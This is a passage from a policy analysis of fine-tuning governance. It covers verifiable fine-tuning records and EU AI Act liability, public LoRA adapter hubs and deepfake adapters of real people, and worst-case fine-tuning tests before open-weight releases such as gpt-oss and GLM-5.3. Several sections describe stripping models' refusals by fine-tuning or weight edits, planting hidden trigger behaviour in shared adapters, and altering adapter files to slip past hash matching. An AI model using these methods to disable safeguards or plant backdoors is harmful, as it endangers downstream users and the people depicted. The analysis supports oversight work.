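The paper reports nearly normal training speed and a practical amount of verification work in tests that included full fine-tuning and parameter-efficient methods. The method also needs storage, which is easier to overlook. In the worked example, an 8-billion-parameter model has 32 layers, and each block covers four layers and three steps. By a rough calculation, the numbers passed between blocks would take up more than 4 terabytes. Saving the adapter and its optimizer at every block boundary would add only about 0.15 terabytes, compared with 30 for full fine-tuning. Larger blocks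 need less storage but take longer to check.

Random checks detect widespread cheating much more reliably than a brief change. The run in this example has about 2,500 blocks. If a tenth of them were false, checking 25 would reveal the cheating 93% of the time. If the company had altered only one group of three steps, which affects eight blocks, the same number of checks would reveal it about 8% of the time, and raising that to 95% would require checking nearly a third of the run. Three steps involve 96 examples, and Qi and colleagues removed GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards with only 10 harmful ones, although their attack trained on them several times.

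AFTUNE is also designed for an honest customer who fears that the company will skip the training or tamper with the model, whereas a regulator worries about a harmful customer and a careless or complicit company. The same records could help the regulator if it chose the blocks and could examine the data. But neither AFTUNE nor VeriLoRA can show that the company performed no other runs, so the regulator would still need a way to find unrecorded work on the company's chips.

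### Who answers for the result

Under the EU's AI Act, the duties attached to a customised model depend partly on who modified it. The European Commission's one-third rule applies only to a downstream actor, meaning someone other than the original provider who is not acting on its behalf. The Commission's footnote on control over the weights uses fine-tuning through an API (a connection that lets a customer's software send requests to the company's) as its example, but the Commission would still decide case by case.

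OpenAI's service is the easy case because the company runs the optimizer, keeps the weights and can switch the tuned model off, while the customer chooses the examples. If control determines who is modifying the model, OpenAI is modifying its own, so the size of the run is irrelevant and the tuned version remains part of the original model's lifecycle. For a model with systemic risk, OpenAI would then find it hard to argue that its duties to assess risks and report serious incidents don't cover the versions it tunes for customers. That seems fair, because only OpenAI can test the tuned model's weights or withdraw them. A customer who builds the tuned model into a product may have its own duties as the provider of an AI system.

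Amazon's service divides control between the model's developer and the cloud company that runs it. The Commission's footnote doesn't settle which of them counts as the modifier. A contract between the two could assign screening and testing, but it wouldn't bind the Commission.

On Tinker, Thinking Machines runs the optimizer, but the customer's program triggers every update and the customer can download the result. If the base model is gpt-oss-120b, the original provider is OpenAI, which has no part in the run. The customer looks more like the modifier than Thinking Machines does, particularly after a download, but which of them is the modifier makes little practical difference. Neither is the original provider, and an ordinary adapter run uses far less than a third of the original compute, so under the indicative test neither becomes the provider of the modified model.

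The guidelines concern only the AI Act and leave liability to other laws. A person harmed by a customised model might therefore have a claim against the customer or the hosting company even if neither has a provider's duties under the Act.

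## Public collections of adapters

A company that fine-tunes models for customers at least knows what it has trained. Anyone can download a published adapter and load it into their own copy of the base model, and the organisation that hosts the file may be the only one that could intervene.

### What people share

The two best-known collections are Hugging Face, which covers every kind of model, and Civitai, which specialises in image generation. Hugging Face grew from just over 300,000 repositories in August 2023, according to *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023), to 2,977,069 models in June 2026, according to its own counter. *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging* (2026) reports that hundreds of thousands of these are LoRA adapters.

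A table from Hugging Face, which dates from mid-2026 at the latest, counts modified models by the organisation that made the base. These are the six organisations with the most adapters:

| Maker of the base models | Base models | Adapters | Adapters as a share of all modified versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 271 | 94,320 | 70% |
| Google | 350 | 38,865 | 52% |
| Black Forest Labs | 17 | 37,779 | 97% |
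| Meta | 72 | 13,225 | 34% |
| Stability AI | 66 | 10,760 | 83% |
| Mistral AI | 55 | 5,974 | 44% |

The full table covers 20 organisations and about 226,000 adapters. Three-quarters of these are for models from Qwen, Google and Black Forest Labs, whose Flux models generate images.

Fortune (2026) reports Alibaba's own claim of more than 300,000 derivatives of Qwen, while Constellation Research quotes a Hugging Face report from the same summer that counts 151,448. In March, Hugging Face (2026) had counted about 113,000 in the Qwen family, or over 200,000 including every model with a Qwen tag, so much of the gap probably comes from different definitions of a derivative.

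*Customization under Fire* (2026) cites a case study in which Runpod, a company that rents out chips, reports that Civitai trained 868,069 LoRAs a month. This is a vendor's figure, and it counts adapters trained, not adapters published.

Adapters are small, so they are easy to store and send. The 88 MB adapter in the earlier worked example is about half a percent of the size of its base model. Image adapters can be much smaller. Those in *Adapters as Data* (2026) have 99,648 parameters at rank 1, which take up about 200 KB at 16 bits per parameter, less than many photo files.

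Most models uploaded to Hugging Face get little use. About half have fewer than 200 downloads, and the 200 most popular account for 49.6% of all downloads.

### How models descend from one another

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traced lines of descent among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. Uploaders can name the model that a new one came from, and the study joined these records into family trees. One IBM model had 146 descendants over five generations, and some lines ran to nearly 40 generations. FLUX.1-dev, from Black Forest Labs, had the most direct descendants.

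Adapters usually are not modified further, and Laufer and colleagues found that they were far less likely than fully fine-tuned models to have other models derived from them. A rule that adds up compute along a chain of modifications would therefore cover fewer long chains of adapters than one would expect from the number of files, at least among adapters whose makers recorded the parent model. Many makers do not record it, and the study could not count those links.

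Information also disappears as models pass from one person to the next. A derived model's documentation is about half as long as its parent's on average, and about 30% of derived models have documentation containing a phrase such as "automatically generated". The licence changed in 15% of recorded cases, usually towards fewer restrictions. Google's Gemma licence requires anyone who passes on a modified model to include the agreement, and it prohibits sexually explicit uses. When the licence of a Gemma derivative changed, it most often became Apache 2.0 or MIT, which have no such terms.

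Laufer and colleagues suggest that pressure towards openness outweighs the fear of legal enforcement, though some uploaders may have picked a familiar licence without reading the old one. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), however, found that a growing share of downloads goes to models whose licences restrict use. Both can be true if the makers of base models are writing stricter terms and the people who adapt those models are dropping those restrictions. This makes it unlikely that uploaders would reliably pass on the training compute figures a regulator would need to apply a cumulative threshold.

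### One trainer, many users

When someone publishes an adapter, other people can use the modification without training anything. The person who made the adapter collects examples, runs the optimizer and uploads the file, and users only download the file and run forward passes. A rule on training therefore applies only to the person who made the adapter, whether or not loading an unmerged adapter counts as modifying the model.

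In practice the rule may not apply to that person either. Training an image adapter can take as little as 15 minutes on a consumer graphics card, which is far too little computation to reach even the draft treaty's reporting threshold. The trainer may also be anonymous, live in another country or have finished before the rule took effect.

Commercial services let people use adapters without training them. *Co-occurrence Patterns of LoRA Adapters in Production Diffusion Model Inference Services* (2026) analyses 24 days of records from an Alibaba image service. Of 26,823 requests, 4,494 (16.8%) loaded at least one adapter, and 874 different adapters appear in the records. A request can combine several adapters, each with its own strength. Someone could load one adapter for a person's face and another for a type of image, and get a result that neither adapter's trainer had made or perhaps intended.

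### Adapters that depict real people

The best-documented harm from shared adapters comes from those that generate images of real people without their consent. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) covers all 34,439 models on Civitai that their uploaders had tagged "Celebrity", a tag used almost exclusively for photorealistic models of identifiable people. At least 80% were LoRA adapters. People had downloaded the tagged models 14.9 million times since November 2022, an average of about 430 times each.

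The tag depends on the uploader, so the researchers also examined models by hand. They searched Civitai and Hugging Face for versions of Stable Diffusion and Flux, removed those with very few downloads, and labelled the remaining 15,349 using their names and descriptions. About 2,080 were intended to depict real people, including 7% of the Stable Diffusion versions and 29% of the Flux versions. Of those 2,080, 96% depicted women. In December 2024, 44% of the new Flux adapters on Civitai depicted real people.

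Many of the subjects were actors and musicians, but some were hardly public figures. One person tagged as a celebrity had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. Guides on Civitai recommend 20 to 30 pictures for training a Flux adapter, fewer than many people have posted of themselves.

Hawkins and colleagues generated no images, for ethical reasons, so they couldn't measure how many of these adapters people used for sexual content. The tags give some indication, since uploaders tagged 14.5% of the celebrity models "sexy". They tagged only 46 "nsfw", but Civitai prohibited sexual depictions of real people, which gave uploaders a reason not to advertise that use. The study also missed anything that people trained at home or exchanged privately.

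### What Civitai and its payment companies did

Civitai had tolerated and sometimes encouraged these models. 404 Media's *Giant AI Platform Introduces ‘Bounties’ for Deepfakes of Real People* describes a feature that let users offer a reward for an adapter they wanted. Many requests were for adapters depicting celebrities and influencers, almost all of them women, and at least one was for an adapter depicting a private person. Civitai's rules covered the sample images on a model's page more clearly than the model itself, so an uploader could comply by posting only decent samples.

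Payment companies changed this within weeks. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reports that Civitai responded to their pressure by banning several kinds of sexual content, stopping people from earning money on depictions of real people and making such content harder to find. According to LA Weekly, Civitai's card processor nevertheless stopped handling its payments from May 23, 2025.

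The day before, Civitai announced in *Policy Update* (2025) that it would remove every model and image depicting a real person, including innocent ones. It called the change a condition for continuing talks with specialist payment companies. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* adds that Civitai cited new AI regulation in the United States and Europe. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reports that a competitor, Tensor.Art, then restricted celebrity and pornographic models too, though Tensor.Art called the restriction temporary.

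Civitai gave uploaders a short time to retrieve their files, and its users organised on the chat service Discord to save as many as they could. 404 Media later found more than 5,000 of the banned models on Hugging Face. A narrower search by Hawkins and colleagues had found 197 models of real people there. At 88 MB each, 5,000 adapters would take up 440 GB, which fits on one portable drive.

The ban made these adapters harder to find, since 5,000 is about a seventh of the number that Hawkins and colleagues had counted on Civitai. But it depended on the company needing card payments, so a free website could ignore the same pressure. The pressure also came from private firms that had no duty to weigh the interests of artists or of the people depicted.

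### Hidden behaviour in shared adapters

An adapter can also harm the person who downloads it. For example, files in some older formats can contain hidden code that runs when the user opens them. Malware scanners can look for such code, and the newer safetensors format avoids the risk by storing only numbers.

The numbers themselves can still be harmful. A malicious trainer can make an adapter that does its advertised job but misbehaves under certain conditions. Ordinary use won't reveal this, nor will tests that don't create those conditions. *Customization under Fire* presents an attack of this general kind on image adapters. It notes that people choose adapters by their sample images, titles and ratings, and have no practical way to check that an adapter is safe.

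Host websites are less able than fine-tuning companies to find adapters with hidden faults, because a host often has only the finished file, while an auditing agent at a fine-tuning company can read the training data. A host could still audit its most popular adapters. Downloads are so concentrated that a small number of audits would protect many users, but they would do little for someone whose likeness is in an adapter with 50 downloads.

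### What a host can be asked to do

*Moderating Model Marketplaces* calls Hugging Face a potential "chokepoint" for AI policy because so many developers distribute their work through it. Some of the measures available to such a host would work much better than others.

Labels naming the base model are the easiest to require. Hugging Face already has a field for this, but searches by model name still return unreliable results. *Audit Before You Merge* (2026) tested 80 random adapters from such searches on the base model the researchers had specified, and only six passed. Of the adapters that loaded, 66% were for a different base, such as another version of the same model, and many of those probably worked on their own base. Another 18% had numbers so close to zero that they changed almost nothing.

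A host could check automatically that an adapter's matrices fit the declared base model. This would catch gross errors but could miss a wrong version of the right model, because two versions often have matrices of the same size. Requiring a cryptographic fingerprint of the base weights would identify the exact version, if the uploader supplied it honestly. Accurate labels would help users and researchers and let a regulator see which base models people modify most, but they wouldn't reveal what an adapter does.

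Checking **uploaders' identities** looks more promising for adapters of real people, because relatively few accounts posted most of them. Hawkins and colleagues found 2,804 accounts behind the celebrity models on Civitai. Half of these accounts had posted only one model each, so the other half had posted about 96% of the total. One account had posted 975. Banning the most active accounts would have removed a large part of the supply, but a banned user can open a new account unless the host verifies identities. Verification would burden the many hobbyists and researchers who publish harmless work under a pseudonym. A host could limit it to people who upload models of identifiable individuals, and ask them for proof of consent, as Hawkins and colleagues suggest.

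Removing models that break a host's rules works when the host looks for violations itself. Civitai reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models designed to produce child sexual abuse material, and Hawkins and colleagues found no models on the site intended for photorealistic images of minors. By contrast, Hugging Face prohibited content published without the consent of the people it represents, but still hosted the 197 models the researchers found. The researchers think Hugging Face may have been acting mainly on complaints.

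A host can use **hash matching** to block re-uploads of files it has removed. It keeps a fingerprint of each removed file and compares new uploads against the list. If Civitai had shared such a list, Hugging Face could have recognised exact copies of the banned models as they were uploaded. But changing a single number in a file completely changes its fingerprint, and a LoRA file is easy to change without affecting the adapter's behaviour. For example, doubling every number in $B$ and halving every number in $A$ gives a different file with the same product $BA$, so the adapter behaves exactly as before.

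A host could defeat that trick by calculating the fingerprint from $BA$ instead. Someone could still avoid a match by adding a little noise, training for a few more steps or merging the adapter into a full model. To catch these changes, the host would need a looser comparison, which risks blocking legitimate files. Matching is still worthwhile against people who re-upload files unchanged, as most would in a hurried archiving effort.

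These measures let hosts control how easily strangers can find a finished adapter, which matters because 15 million downloads came from a single website. They do not affect files that people exchange on Discord or by direct transfer, and a host cannot stop someone with 20 photographs from training a new adapter at home.

### The European ban on intimate imagery

Amendments to the EU's AI Act that took effect in July 2026 ban AI-generated intimate imagery from December 2, 2026. How far the ban applies to adapters depends on its exact terms and on how authorities interpret them. The Act's original prohibitions concern placing an AI system on the market, putting it into service or using it. If the new ban works the same way, it most clearly covers a website that loads adapters for its users and returns finished images, because the website operates an AI system.

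An adapter file fits less well, since it can't produce an image without its base model. An authority might argue that a file built for sexual images of a named woman is a component of a prohibited system. That argument would be much harder to make about an adapter that only reproduces her face. A website that only stores either file doesn't obviously provide or use a system. Someone who combines the adapter and the base model at home does use one, but the Act's duties on users don't apply to individuals whose use is purely personal, so national criminal law would probably have to deal with that person.

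The EU's Digital Services Act gives hosts a more direct basis for action. Hawkins and colleagues note that it requires websites with user-generated content to have procedures for reporting and removing illegal material. A host would then have to decide whether the adapter itself is illegal or only the images that people make with it. The procedure also depends on someone reporting the file, and a private person may never learn that an adapter of her exists.

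## Judging a weight release by what fine-tuning could make of the model

A website can delete an adapter, but anyone with the base model can train another. The developer of an open-weight model can prevent this only by not publishing the weights. Some researchers and companies therefore want developers to base the decision to publish on the model's worst-case fine-tuned capability, which is the most dangerous performance that fine-tuning can produce within a stated budget.

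### Why the rule would apply to the release

The argument starts from the fact that adapters are hard to police one at a time. Someone can remove a model's refusals in two minutes on a privately owned chip, and inspectors have almost no chance of finding that run. Larger runs are easier to find, but once somebody posts the resulting file, it spreads just as freely.

Publishing weights is also irreversible. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the developer permanently loses the ability to detect and disrupt misuse, improve safeguards as people find ways around them, control who has access, and withdraw the model.

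The next premise is that the developer can find out what fine-tuning would do by trying it before release. This is the weakest part of the argument. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) agrees that a worst-case assessment has to include malicious fine-tuning, but adds that it is still unclear how to estimate the worst case rigorously.

If developers can estimate well enough what a model could do after fine-tuning, a release rule based on that estimate avoids most of the problems adapters cause for a weight-update definition. The test measures what the modified model can do, so it doesn't matter whether an attacker would use LoRA or full fine-tuning, or whether they would merge the adapter. The number of FLOP matters only as part of the attacker's budget. This doesn't settle how dangerous a model has to be before its developer should keep the weights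 private, because that depends on how much risk people will accept for the benefits of open models.

### How the test works

A developer can run the test in five steps:

1. Choose an adversary, with a stated budget, skill level and access to data.
2. Train the model to stop refusing harmful requests.
3. Train it further in a dangerous field, using the data and tools that the adversary could get.
4. Evaluate the result on tests from that field, with tools and repeated attempts.
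5. Compare the scores with a fixed danger level and with what people can already obtain.

The result of such an assessment depends largely on which adversary it assumes. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, distinguish ordinary users, skilled developers who can run LoRA on a single machine, professional teams, and actors with resources comparable to those of the model's developer. They point out that a strong team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download. A model developer worried about ordinary users therefore still has to test against a much stronger adversary.

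The comparison in the last step measures marginal risk, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines as the risk that a release adds to what existing models and other technologies pose. A model could score well on a test of biological weapons knowledge and still have a low marginal risk if an equally good free model already exists.

### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

OpenAI ran the best-documented test of this kind on gpt-oss-120b, which it released in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes an adversary who couldn't build such a model from scratch but knew machine learning well, could collect specialist data and had at least a million dollars to spend on chips.

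At $2 an hour, a million dollars would rent an H100 for 500,000 hours. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) puts the model's training at 2.1 million H100-hours, so the adversary could afford almost a quarter of that. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute estimates that 10²⁴ FLOP costs about a million dollars, so the same budget would buy ten times the compute that the draft treaty allows for post-training. The test therefore covers far more than an ordinary adapter run.

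Wallace and colleagues relied mainly on reinforcement learning. To remove refusals, they rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero without reducing its general ability. For biology, they also trained it to search the web and answer specialist questions. Debugging laboratory procedures was its weakest skill, so they had another OpenAI model, o3, insert errors into published procedures and trained gpt-oss to find them.

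The table compares the fine-tuned model with human experts and with three open-weight models of the time: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

| Biology test | Expert score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against experts | Against other open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers about creating a biological threat | About 20% | Higher | About the same |
| Practical knowledge that is hard to find in print | 80% for the experts' consensus | Lower | About the same as Kimi K2 |
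| Errors in published procedures | 54% | Lower | Slightly better than DeepSeek |
| Errors in unpublished procedures | 36.4% | Lower | Clearly better than all three |

Wallace and colleagues also compared their fine-tuned gpt-oss with a version of o3 that didn't refuse. Gpt-oss scored one point higher on practical knowledge and lower on the other tests. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) instead puts gpt-oss 1.2 points behind o3 on practical knowledge. The model card also ranks o3 first on that test, but its results are for the release version of gpt-oss, while Wallace and colleagues used a slightly earlier one. Either way, the two models were nearly equal on that test.

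Wallace and colleagues didn't fine-tune the other open-weight models or give them a browser. This exaggerates the lead of gpt-oss, so the finding of a small marginal risk is more convincing. The comparison with o3 is less reassuring because criminals could not download a version of o3 without safeguards. A model that falls slightly short of o3 could therefore still give them something new.

In cyber security, fine-tuning achieved very little. Wallace and colleagues trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program to find hidden text. On harder challenges held back from training, the improvement was within the margin of error. According to the model card, the fine-tuned model scored three percentage points below o3. Neither model completed any of five simulated network attacks without help. Wallace and colleagues also tried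 supervised fine-tuning, which brought no improvement.

The original model had never refused these cyber tasks, so removing refusals didn't help. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or abandoning a promising approach too soon. Extra attempts would help, but Wallace and colleagues estimate that the model would need 367 tries at each professional-level challenge to solve 75% of them. An attacker could make that many attempts on a private copy of a program, but doing so on a live system would probably attract attention.

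### The reviewers and the release decision

OpenAI asked three outside parties to review its method: METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models; SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit; and Daniel Kang. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11. SecureBio also tested the fine-tuned model and found that it generally beat DeepSeek R1-0528 but was less reliable than o3.

METR (2025) describes its review as intentionally narrow. Its suggestions had to be feasible within 14 business days, and OpenAI didn't ask METR whether releasing the weights was a good idea. METR judged that OpenAI had followed five of its six most urgent recommendations. The exception was a request for clear criteria for what OpenAI calls High capability, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create a known biological threat. OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds in advance but didn't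 share them.

METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI reviewed its account before publication. METR says this didn't change its conclusions, although at OpenAI's request it removed a reference to an earlier draft.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the fine-tuned model didn't reach High capability in biology or cybersecurity. Wallace and colleagues say their results contributed to the decision to release the original model. The experiments support that decision fairly well, but OpenAI chose the adversary, ran the tests, set the limit and judged the result. A legal rule would need a published limit, since an outsider can't otherwise tell whether a model passed.

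### What developers and governments asked for in 2026

Tse and colleagues call worst-case tests with adversarial fine-tuning "a necessary step for open-weight release". One of the two organisations behind their framework is Z.ai, a Chinese company that publishes some of the strongest open-weight models. The framework sorts models into a green zone for full release, a yellow zone for restricted or staged release, and a red zone in which the developer suspends release. A green model must be acceptable even after malicious fine-tuning. But the framework leaves the boundaries between zones to "holistic judgment", the same weakness METR found in OpenAI's process.

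According to Tse and colleagues, the code of practice under the EU's AI Act requires evaluations and adversarial testing of openly licensed models that pose systemic risk. Adversarial testing can consist entirely of prompting, so that phrase alone doesn't guarantee a fine-tuning test. A second draft of guidance from the US standards agency NIST calls for evaluation in each dangerous field and attention to marginal risk, according to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026).

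Government testers haven't always fine-tuned the models they examine. When CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, assessed Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in July 2026, it tested the safeguards only with prompts. It warned that people who run their own copy of the model can get around the safeguards, however well those hold up against prompts.

Company practice also varies. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* promises robust safety testing, staged releases and support for defenders. But Willison (2026) found the model card for the company's first open-weight model, Inkling, much shorter than he had come to expect from American laboratories. The company held back the weights of a smaller version of Inkling until it had finished testing.

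The most important case of the year was GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced on August 14. Z.ai delayed releasing the weights because the model's cyber abilities had grown faster than expected. In an August news report, Baptista and Chen quote an observer who knew of no earlier Chinese lab that had publicly given safety as the reason for such a delay. Z.ai published the weights on August 28, after selected partners had tested the model. Tse and colleagues write that Z.ai completed safety evaluations first, but don't say whether these included malicious fine-tuning.

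Anthropic, which sells closed models and so has a commercial interest in the question, later ran its own tests of GLM-5.3. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that the model built working attacks on Chrome's JavaScript engine in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. After Anthropic edited the weights to weaken the model's refusals, it could still do most of its normal tasks. A smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, combined two known flaws into an attack with 20 minutes of human attention and $20.40 of computing.

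### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

The gap between open and closed models affects how dangerous a release could be and how much it adds to existing risks. CAISI judged GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, to be about as capable overall as GPT-5.2 from December 2025. In cyber security it matched Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026. GLM-5.2 therefore lagged by roughly six months overall and four months in cyber security.

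Results from single benchmarks differ more. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes a July test by the American and British institutes in which Kimi K3, another open-weight model, failed to run its own code on the target in any of 41 ExploitBench tasks. The best closed models, with their safeguards off, succeeded in an average of 20. A few weeks later, Anthropic made 410 attempts with GLM-5.3 on the same benchmark, though perhaps with different settings. According to Z.ai's own figures, reported in KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026), GLM-5.3 was slightly better than Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at finding flaws but worse than both at exploiting them.

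The evidence suggests a gap of months, though its size depends on the task. Even if the gap is short, an open release could give some attackers an advantage that lasts longer. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* distinguishes the lag between release dates from the time a particular attacker needs to find a substitute. A criminal banned from a closed service, for example, may have no substitute until somebody publishes comparable weights.

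### Better methods than the test assumed

Someone may later fine-tune the model with more money, better data or better methods than the developer used in the test. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they used small training sets and simple tools, and that further pretraining on biology might have added more. METR notes that the test excluded adversaries with larger budgets, and gives the example of a biology start-up that heavily retrains the model for its own work and then publishes the result.

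GLM-5.3 shows how much later training can add. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai said that GLM-5.3 used the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training". The ExploitBench score rose from 24.4 for GLM-5.2 to 54.4 for GLM-5.3. GLM-5.2 was already an open-weight model, and a fine-tuning test with a modest budget could have badly underestimated what its base model could do. However, few attackers could match Z.ai's resources.

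A developer can test with a generous budget and leave a margin below the danger level. OpenAI's tests had such a margin because they used its own training methods, which outsiders didn't have. But margins shrink over time. If the computation needed for a given result falls by a factor of three each year, after two years an attacker could get the tested result for a ninth of the money. That rate comes from pretraining and may not hold for fine-tuning, but the computation needed for fine-tuning is probably falling too. A worst-case estimate therefore needs an expiry date as well as a budget, and the developer can't recall the weights when that date passes.

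### A baseline that rises with each release

Comparing each release with existing models can let the overall danger grow in small steps. Suppose the best open-weight model scores 40 on a test, a score of 60 would be dangerous, and the rule allows any release that scores at most five points above the current best. Four successive releases that each gain five points would all pass, and the last would score 60.

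OpenAI had planned to compare gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, but Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out during the study. Their scores were high enough that gpt-oss no longer looked like a significant advance in biology. A developer could thus pass this kind of comparison because competitors had released their models first, whether or not those competitors had run a similar test.

Wallace and colleagues recognise the problem and recommend considering absolute risk as well. An absolute limit stops the series at a fixed point, whatever other companies have released. But once one company has released a model above the limit, holding others to it protects the public much less. The limit works well only if most developers who could reach it comply.

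### Costs to small developers

A university group could not afford a fine-tuning test that costs a million dollars. Even for gpt-oss, which would have taken about $4.2 million in chip time to train at $2 per chip-hour, the test would have added almost a quarter to that cost. Large companies could afford the test more easily, so requiring it for every weight release would favour them.

Tse and colleagues would scale the testing to the model's capability. Releases that exceed the best closed models would get the most intensive evaluation and an outside audit, while those well below them would need only a simplified evaluation. This would spare most small developers the heavier testing, but the best closed models keep improving, so a model could be well below them and still be more dangerous than anything available two years earlier. Exempting models below a fixed capability level would avoid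 this problem. A developer could check a model against that level by removing its refusals with a short fine-tuning run and testing it, and carry out the full procedure only if the scores came close to the level.

People who publish ordinary adapters shouldn't have to repeat the test, because the base model's developer has already accounted for fine-tuning runs of that size. The start-up in METR's example should repeat it, because its retraining went beyond what OpenAI had tested.

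### The benefits of open weights

Open weights let outside researchers examine a model's inner workings, let hospitals keep patient data on their own machines, and let small companies build products without depending on a few suppliers. AISI uses open-weight models in some of its safety research. Defenders can also adapt a model to search their own software for flaws.

In July 2026 a group of companies made this case in an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counts 235 signatories, including Nvidia and Amazon. Many of them profit from open models, but that doesn't make the argument wrong. The letter points out that closed models aren't automatically safe, because attackers can breach or misuse them and outsiders may not notice when they fail. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) adds that customers can also remove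 safeguards through a hosted fine-tuning service, so restricting open weights addresses only part of the problem.

These are strong arguments against a general ban on open weights, but a worst-case test would restrict only the models that fail it. The comparison with hosted services is weaker, because a company that runs such a service keeps some control over what it trains.

A developer whose model fails has options besides secrecy. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes several levels of openness that depend on demonstrated safety. The developer could give vetted researchers and defenders access first, or offer the model only through its own service. Staged access preserves many of the benefits while it lasts. If the developer publishes the weights two weeks later, as with GLM-5.3, defenders get a head start, but the delay doesn't reduce what attackers can eventually do with the weights.

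### Releases from other countries

A national rule can't stop a foreign company from publishing weights that anyone can download. If American developers withheld a model and a Chinese company released an equivalent one three months later, attackers would have to wait three months and American companies might lose customers. A rule in one country achieves less as the gap between developers narrows.

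A short delay can still be useful if defenders spend it repairing software. Countries can also apply their rules to foreign companies that want to do business there, though this won't affect an anonymous upload. International agreement would work better. Z.ai's delay and its part in writing the framework suggest that at least one leading Chinese developer accepts some of the reasoning, but neither commits the company to withholding a model that fails.

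### Models already released and stolen weights

A rule on releases does nothing about models that are already public. The press reported Anthropic's findings on GLM-5.3 about a month after the weights were released, when the only remaining question was how to limit the harm. Tse and colleagues say that if a released model later turns out to belong in the red zone, the rest of society has to respond. For example, software companies would have to fix flaws faster, and firms that make DNA to order would have to screen their orders. Filtering pretraining data or using more tamper-resistant training could protect only later models.

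The rule also doesn't cover theft. A thief who copies a closed model's weights can fine-tune them as freely as published ones, and the strongest closed models still outperform open ones at many tasks. The developer may never have tested how dangerous fine-tuning could make the model, because it never intended to release the weights. Preventing theft depends on the security of the developer's computers and staff, and a release test can help only by showing which weights most need protecting.
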